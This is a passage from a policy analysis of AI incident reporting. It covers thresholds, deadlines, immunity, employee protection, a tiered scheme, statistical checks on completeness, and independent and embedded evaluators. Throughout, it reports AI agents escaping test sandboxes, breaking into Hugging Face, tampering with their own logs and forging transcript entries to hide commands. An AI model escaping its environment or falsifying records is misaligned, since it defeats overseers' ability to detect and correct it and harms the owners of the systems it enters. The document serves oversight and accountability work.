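A law that requires reports only after harm has practical advantages. Companies can usually tell when it applies, and officials receive few reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends that mandatory AI reporting start with a narrow set of severe events, arguing that broad criteria produce inconsistent reports and bury the important ones. The US drug regulator started its Sentinel monitoring system with narrow criteria and expanded it later.

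A harm threshold would have missed the flight that nearly hit the mountain in 1974, and a report of that near miss could have saved 92 people. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what officials know about a risk. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, revealed a model's advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or showed that a safeguard had failed. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would qualify even if no one had been hurt. They would keep narrow definitions for duties that demand more work than a short report.

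The two proposals are more similar than they seem, because the severe events Gailmard and colleagues describe include security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", which don't have to injure anyone. The harder problem is finding wording that a company can't easily dispute. After an incident, staff can say that they more or less expected it. It is easier to establish whether a model or an intruder got past a barrier that the vendor relied on. OpenAI's agents got past such a barrier in May 2026, two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

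A lower threshold could overwhelm the authority, because investigators are already examining tens of thousands of episodes. Aviation suggests that the volume is manageable. According to AOPA, NASA received 94,302 reports in 2017 and had 28 full- and part-time staff, or about 3,400 reports per person. The staff screen every report but select only about 7% for the public database. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, a former director of the system, defends collecting reports that look trivial, because several together can reveal a serious underlying problem.

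An AI incident may take much longer to assess than a pilot's report, since an analyst might have to read a long transcript. The vendor could therefore group the attempts its safeguards blocked and send only the number in each group.

The authority should also be able to revise the list of reportable events. Arnold and Llerena point out that some events will matter less once people understand them. Gailmard and colleagues note that California has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

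### A short notice, then a full report

A single, fairly late deadline gives the authority one report that is more likely to be right. Reporting early risks errors, as when Anthropic later had to revise its first account of its break-ins in several places. But other developers may need a warning within hours, and a company that must get everything right the first time has a good excuse to wait.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that when quick reporting would interfere with the response to an incident, the company should send only a simple notice at first, then a full report once it has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for it. Aviation's original 1976 rules similarly let pilots notify NASA within five days and send the complete report within 15.

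The notice could be a few sentences giving the date, the product or model, what happened, who might be affected and whether it is still going on. For the full report, Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders had about the Hugging Face breach. They include:

- how hard it was for the model to get out of its test environment
- which prompts and incentives the developer had given it
- how its safeguards differed from those of the public version
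- whether the developer had seen similar incidents before
- how long it took to detect and stop the model
- what the developer will change before it restarts the tests

OpenAI's August report answered some of these questions, but it left out the prompt.

The law could also encourage companies to look for incidents by starting the deadline when a company should have noticed one. Aviation's current rule does this for pilots, whose 10 days to report can start when they "should have been aware" of the violation. Under a similar rule for AI, a vendor that left a clear alert unread for a month would already be late. To make this fair, the law would have to specify which logs a vendor must keep and how often it must review them, or nobody could tell what the vendor should have noticed.

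### Who reports, and to whom

The vendor usually has the best evidence, so any legal duty to report should fall mainly on it. But a duty covers only the events that legislators thought of. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose a hybrid system. Vendors would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could also report. Gailmard and colleagues similarly want a duty for the main AI developers and voluntary reports from users and from companies that build on those developers' models.

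Users can report harm that the vendor disputes or hasn't noticed. If a customer reports a theft of files and the vendor has reported nothing, the authority knows to question the vendor. Many user reports will be mistaken, because a user may see only a strange answer. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that the agency does not verify the reports it receives. Unverified reports are acceptable for spotting hazards, but not for punishing anyone or counting incidents.

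The FAA's failed programme is a strong argument for sending AI incident reports to a body that can't fine the people who file them. Gailmard and colleagues want AI incidents to be reported through existing systems where possible, so a failure in a medical device would still go to the drug and device regulator. These aims conflict when the body that already receives the reports also enforces the rules. An independent intake office could resolve this by passing each agency the information it needs while withholding near-miss reports from the officials who impose fines.

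Dixon and Frase also want an independent board to investigate major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. They suggest that AI systems could have something like a flight recorder. For AI agents, the recorder would have to be out of the model's reach, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own logs.

### Confidential or public reports

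Companies will be more candid if they know their trade secrets and unfixed flaws will stay private. But customers can't act on reports they never see, and officials may lack the expertise to understand them. Arnold and Llerena write that some of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of rival developers. They also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a developer's internal use of its models.

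Gailmard and colleagues surveyed 11 reporting systems, from vaccines to cybersecurity, and found that all of them gave the public access to at least some data. Researchers have used the drug regulator's database to find early signs of dangerous drug interactions. A database of AI incidents could similarly help researchers find attacks that work on several vendors' products.

Attackers could also use published incident reports, but knowing how an attack was done helps them much more than knowing that it happened. The authority can therefore publish the date, product and harm immediately and withhold the method until there is a fix.

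Whether to name the vendor is a harder choice. NASA's published reports refer to a fictional "Airport ZZZ", which works because there are so many airports. There are fewer AI vendors, so industry-wide totals of near misses would hide a company's identity better than a detailed account with its name removed. Arnold and Llerena favour letting companies anonymise and combine reports, so that the law doesn't punish those that look hardest for problems. But when someone outside the company has suffered harm or may have been exposed, the public report should name the vendor, because the people affected need to know which product to check.

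### Legal protection for prompt reports

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. With "use immunity", the authority can't use the report itself as evidence against the person who filed it. With "transactional immunity", that person escapes punishment for the violation in exchange for reporting it, even if the authority has other evidence. He thinks a reporting system needs use immunity to succeed but could do without transactional immunity.

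This distinction is useful for AI. A regulator could promise not to fine a developer based on its own report, but still act on a victim's complaint or on logs it obtained independently. Gailmard and colleagues go further and suggest a safe harbour from punitive enforcement for companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent.

Companies could abuse such protection by reporting every violation just to avoid a fine. The FAA worried about this in the 1970s, when one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 its head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish what he called "blanket immunity". Pilots' organisations objected, and the FAA settled for a narrower waiver. The number of reports has grown enormously since then, so limits on immunity don't have to end reporting. AOPA also found that about 42% of reports involve no violation, so many people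 report without needing protection.

The aviation conditions would need some changes for AI. A rule that excludes anyone with a violation in the previous five years would soon exclude every large developer. A better rule would withdraw protection when a developer repeats a failure it had promised to fix. Victims should keep their right to sue, although this preserves one of developers' main reasons for silence. Under the earlier cost model, protection encourages reporting most if it covers only developers that report.

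### Penalties for late and incomplete reports

A fine for late reporting should grow with each day of delay. If the whole fine is due as soon as the deadline passes, a company that has missed it gains nothing by reporting late rather than never. Suppose the fine for lateness is $100,000 a day, up to $10 million, and the fine for concealment is up to 3% of annual turnover. A large developer that is a week late owes $700,000 and still has a strong reason to report.

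Leaving out important facts deserves a larger penalty than reporting late. Cruise did file reports, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. If the law punishes only late reports, companies will send prompt ones with little in them.

It is hard to prove that a company left something out on purpose. One remedy is to require a named executive to sign the report and list what the company has not yet checked. The list would show whether a missing fact was unknown at the time or withheld. Honest corrections should carry no penalty.

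### Models that have not been released

Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting laws should focus more on models that the public can't use. They point out that the gap between internal and public models may grow. A law that applies only once a model is released wouldn't cover its earlier internal use.

The main objection is that developers will test less if every bad result means a report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company will skip risk assessments or do them badly if only an assessment can trigger a report and the law doesn't say what the assessment must contain, so they want minimum requirements for assessments. For most events, they also favour regular reports over separate ones, citing METR's argument that a fixed schedule saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a launch.

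A developer should not have to file a separate report when a model misbehaves in a test designed to make it misbehave, provided the model stays inside the test environment. If the model gets out, the developer should report the escape whether or not the model is on sale, because the owner of the system it reaches faces the same problem either way.

### Protection for employees

Aviation reporting rules protect the person who made or saw the mistake. An AI company's employees may be the only people who know that it has hidden an incident, but they can lose their jobs for telling anyone. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a case.

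By 2 October, Tech Times UK had reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) sets out the accounts both sides gave a week later. OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

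The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

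Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information policy while doing useful safety work. Nobody can settle this without seeing the policy and the messages. But the dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI was right, because employees who don't know what they may tell an outside investigator will probably say less.

Clearer rules would help both sides. Before an outside investigation starts, the company and the investigator could agree in writing what staff may share. The law could also let employees and contractors report incidents and near misses directly to the intake office, even if the event turns out not to be reportable. If the company dismissed someone soon after they made a report, it would have to show an independent arbiter that it had an unrelated reason.

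Companies will object that protecting employees who report incidents invites leaks, so the law can limit the protection to reports made to named recipients that have a duty of confidentiality. The protection wouldn't cover an employee who sold model weights or posted attack code online, and a company could still dismiss someone for misconduct it could prove.

### Sorting six events into three tiers

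These choices can fit into a three-tier scheme. The deadlines are suggestions, and the office in the table is the independent one that can't impose fines.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The vendor's safeguards held | A safeguard failed, but there is no sign that anyone outside was affected | Someone was hurt, or a person or model got into an outsider's systems or took customer data or model weights |
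| Deadline | Totals every three months | Notice in 72 hours, full report in 30 days | Notice in 24 hours, full report in 30 days |
| Recipient | The office | The office, and any customers who were exposed | The office, the regulator and everyone affected |
| Publication | Yearly totals for the industry | A summary after the fix or after 90 days, naming the vendor only if customers were exposed | A notice naming the vendor within a week, and the full report later without attack details |
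| Protection | No use in enforcement | No use in enforcement | A smaller penalty for prompt reports |

Here is how six invented events would fall:

| Event | Tier |
|---|---|
| A model looks for a way out of its sandbox (a closed test environment) and finds none | 1 |
| A model gets out of its sandbox to the internet and downloads a public document | 2 |
| A mail assistant has a flaw that could leak files, and the vendor's logs cover only part of the period | 2 |
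| A model in a test guesses a password and reads files on a small firm's server | 3 |
| An intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model | 3 |
| Strangers use hidden instructions in emails to take files from 1,000 customers | 3 |

If the first event happened 4,000 times in two million test runs, the vendor would report only those two numbers. The office could then calculate the rate, 0.2%, and ask questions if it doubled the next quarter.

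The third event is the invented mail assistant from earlier, whose vendor concluded that it didn't have to tell anyone. If the vendor's engineers confirmed the flaw on 20 April, the office would now receive a notice by 23 April and a full report by 20 May. Customers would learn when the flaw was open and which days the logs don't cover. If a customer then found evidence of a theft, the event would move to tier 3.

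The small firm's server belongs in tier 3 even if the model did no damage, because the firm needs to check its own systems and won't know to until someone tells it. The theft of the weights belongs there too, although the only victim so far is the developer. In that case, the regulator could postpone the public notice for a few weeks if publishing it sooner would alert the thief.

Vendors would have a reason to classify events as tier 2, where the protection is stronger. The test for tier 3 is therefore whether a person or model got in, which is harder to dispute than how much harm followed. A vendor that knowingly chose the wrong tier would lose its protection.

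The line between the lower tiers is harder to draw, because a model may get past one barrier and stop at the next. If every such case counted as a failure, the office would receive many reports about minor barriers. If only the outermost barrier counted, OpenAI's discovery on 5 July 2026 that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system might have appeared only in a quarterly total. A workable rule would require each vendor, before testing starts, to give the office a list of the barriers it relies on, and then to report whenever one fails.

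## Testing whether the reports are complete

Even under a well-designed rule, an authority hears only about incidents that vendors noticed and chose to report. It can estimate how many incidents a vendor left out by comparing the vendor's reports with a list of incidents compiled by someone else, or by inspecting a sample of the vendor's logs.

### Comparing two lists

Suppose a vendor reports 40 incidents in a year. Over the same year researchers, customers and journalists find 30, of which 12 are also on the vendor's list. The vendor therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders know about, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders never found, its 40 reports are 40% of the total:

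40 × 30 / 12 = 100

On this estimate, the vendor's list is missing 60 incidents. Outsiders found 18 of them, and the other 42 are on neither list. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones are in the next catch. Because the numbers here are small, the 95% range for the total number of incidents is roughly 65 to 130, even if chance is the only source of error.

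The method assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition, and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same event. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is often false, because dramatic break-ins tend to appear on both lists, while obscure ones tend to appear on neither. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

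For example, suppose there are 100 conspicuous incidents and 100 obscure ones. The vendor and the outsiders each list half of the conspicuous incidents and a tenth of the obscure ones, so each list has 60 entries. About 26 incidents appear on both lists, 25 of them conspicuous. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 26, or about 138, when the true total is 200. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for obscure incidents depends on a single match. No version of the method can count incidents that had no chance of reaching either list.

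Some errors make the estimate too high. If the authority misses two of the 12 matches, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120. It could easily miss a match with an entry like the OECD monitor's first entry on the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't name OpenAI. Bounties that pay for silence also raise the estimate, because they keep incidents the vendor knows about off the outsiders' list.

A vendor can also defeat the test by reporting whatever is already public. If its 40 reports included all 30 of the outsiders' incidents, the formula would give a total of 40 and the vendor would appear to have reported everything. The authority should therefore count a match only if the vendor filed its report before the outsiders published. It should also remove entries that outsiders copied from the vendor's own announcements. If six of the 12 matches were copies, removing them would leave 24 entries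 on the outsiders' list and six matches, raising the estimate to 160.

Most AI vendors have too few known incidents for this method to give a stable estimate. In the original example, an overlap of two would give a total of 600, and an overlap of one would give 1,200. The method is better suited to the whole industry, or to common events such as product flaws.

### Auditing a random sample of logs

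An inspector who can read a vendor's logs doesn't need a second list. Suppose the inspector checks 300 randomly chosen test runs, each one attempt by a model at a task, and finds no incidents. If 1% of all runs contained an incident, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but that could still mean 1,000 runs with incidents out of 100,000. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit, so 3,000 clean runs would lower it to about 0.1%.

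Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026 involved six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. An inspector would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Inspectors would do better to sample heavily from runs where an incident could do the most harm, such as those with internet access, and lightly from the rest.

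These figures assume that the inspector recognises every incident in the sample. If the inspector misses half of them, the 1% limit becomes about 2%. The authority can measure the share missed by planting realistic fake incidents in the logs. If a search finds 18 of 20 planted incidents and nine real ones, the logs probably contain about ten real ones, provided the fakes are as hard to spot as real incidents.

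Audits can also measure underreporting directly. If a sample contains six reportable incidents and the vendor had reported two of them, the best estimate is that it reports a third of such incidents. But with only six incidents, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

### Counting runs as well as incidents

If a vendor reports 20 incidents in 100,000 runs one quarter and 30 in 300,000 the next, the count has risen by half but the rate has fallen by half. An authority that collects only the count would wrongly conclude that the vendor had become less safe. METR's May 2026 report on four large developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count shows that the problem isn't confined to one company, but it can't alone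 show how common the behaviour is.

For agents, incidents per thousand hours of operation with internet access would be more informative than incidents per run. Runs that never had access to an outside system can't produce a break-in, and including millions of them would make the per-run rate look tiny. Runs also vary in length, from a minute to several days.

Reported incidents can rise even as a product becomes safer. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 100 to 80 while the share that the vendor finds and reports rises from 20% to 50%. Reports then double from 20 to 40. Repeated audits or planted incidents can show whether the reported share has changed. Sorting incidents by when they happened also helps, because incidents found by searching old logs will otherwise look like a sudden wave of failures.

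### Logs with gaps and false entries

An audit can't find what is missing from the logs. The best evidence on this problem comes from the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators had two separate records of the same events: about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate.

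To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because technical resets erased recent activity. Allowing for this, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, since even if they had found all 100, up to 3% of the board's messages could plausibly be missing from the transcripts.

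Some entries were also false. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain clear examples. These were all small, obvious tests, and Wijk and colleagues warn that they could have missed more skilful forgeries. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had administrator access to the system that stored it, so the board could have been incomplete too. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy much, but could not rule it out.

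The way a company selects logs can mislead investigators even if nobody has tampered with the logs. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196 from a broader search for any agent that had used the message board. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" with the fuller set. An inspector should therefore start from an index of every run and draw the sample without the company's help.

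Besides keeping logs out of the model's reach, vendors could send the authority a daily count of runs and a digital fingerprint of each log file. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. It doesn't reveal entries that were false when the system recorded them, so to catch those an inspector needs a separate record, such as network traffic or the logs of the company on the other end of the connection.

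### What public collections contain

Public collections of AI incidents are an obvious source for a second list, but they mostly depend on news that has already come out:

| Collection | Where entries come from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press reports and public submissions | Incidents that no journalist or member of the public noticed |
| OECD incident monitor | News articles, which software finds and sorts | Incidents without news coverage |
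| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme | Voluntary reports from organisations, which MITRE anonymises for members | Incidents that organisations prefer not to share |

Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would be a poor test of completeness because both rely heavily on the press. The same stories would appear in both, so the formula would greatly underestimate the total. MITRE's scheme is a more independent source, but its anonymised entries are hard to match to a named vendor's reports.

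No published study seems to measure what share of AI security incidents any of these collections contains. Someone could measure it, much as researchers did for drug reactions, by searching the collections for the 44 incidents that METR documented in May. Developers had helped identify those incidents by sharing non-public information. If four of the 44 had a matching entry in a public database, its coverage of that kind of incident would be about 9%. Its coverage of customer data theft could be quite different.

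### Three investigators and six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist wrote the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the attack, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The investigators therefore couldn't test whether OpenAI had disclosed all its incidents.

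They interviewed nine researchers and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

Most of those credits paid for AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues found repeated mistakes in this analysis. For example, an early chart left out a large amount of data, and a summary didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change. They noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have caught one. They believe the investigation would have been infeasible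 in the time available without AI.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The investigators also disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their substantive claims. Readers therefore have good reason to trust the facts in the report more than they trust that it left out nothing important.

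Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, but object that a company with a great deal at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They acknowledge that OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for limiting the investigation. Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators voluntarily.

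On 28 July, the day before the terms with OpenAI were settled, METR published a much more thorough plan for investigating cases in which agents act against people's intentions. Companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst. According to The Decoder, the researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

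Searching the training data would be especially useful for judging completeness, because it could show how often the behaviour had occurred before anyone reported it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it would be too slow to replace an early notice. It would also be too expensive for minor incidents. METR suggests doing a narrower investigation first to establish the basic facts.

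### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, both companies agreed to longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

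A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The non-profit Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which makes a detailed comparison possible:

| | August review at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Seven questions about one attack | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI's tests of model alignment |
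| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the outsiders can say about redactions | Whether important information is missing | Whether they think a redaction is justified | Whether the restrictions affected their conclusions |
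| Other limits on publication | None stated | No veto | No results about models that are only used internally |

METR's position at Anthropic has improved a good deal. For its earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing.

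Even if a vendor gives up its veto, readers may not see the evidence. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, based on about fifteen interviews and eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. That assessment concerned research speed, which is hard to discuss without revealing trade secrets, so a report on incidents might need fewer redactions.

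The terms bar Transluce from publishing results about OpenAI's internal models. This is a serious gap, because the July attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never released. Transluce can still give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

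Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has a broader assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining training, tests and internal use for signs that models undermine human control. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

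In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies and holds no power that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but banks can't remove those examiners.

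Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but METR can still help uncover missed incidents, as happened with Anthropic's fourth break-in. An evaluator is most likely to do this if it can look beyond its assigned subject. METR's terms at Anthropic seem to allow that, while Transluce's mostly don't.

### A checklist for a reporting dataset

1. Read the definition of an incident. If it requires death or a billion dollars of damage, a count of zero says very little about security.
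2. Find out where each entry came from, and set aside any that outsiders copied from the vendor before comparing lists.
3. Check for separate dates for the event, its discovery and the report. Use the date of the event to look for trends.
4. Ask how many runs, hours or customers the count covers, and how many of those could have produced an incident.
5. Ask which logs the vendor searched, how far back they go and how many planted incidents the search found.
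6. Compare the dataset with an independent list. Give the estimated total as a range, and treat it as a minimum if both lists favour conspicuous incidents.
7. If someone audited the logs, find out who drew the sample. For an audit that found nothing, divide three by the number of runs inspected to get the highest plausible rate.
8. Look for a second record, such as a victim's logs, that could expose gaps or false entries in the vendor's.
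9. For an outside review, check who chose the reviewers, the period and the questions, and what access the company refused.
10. Judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it considered how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. If the reviewers were not free to comment on redactions, assume that something important could be missing.
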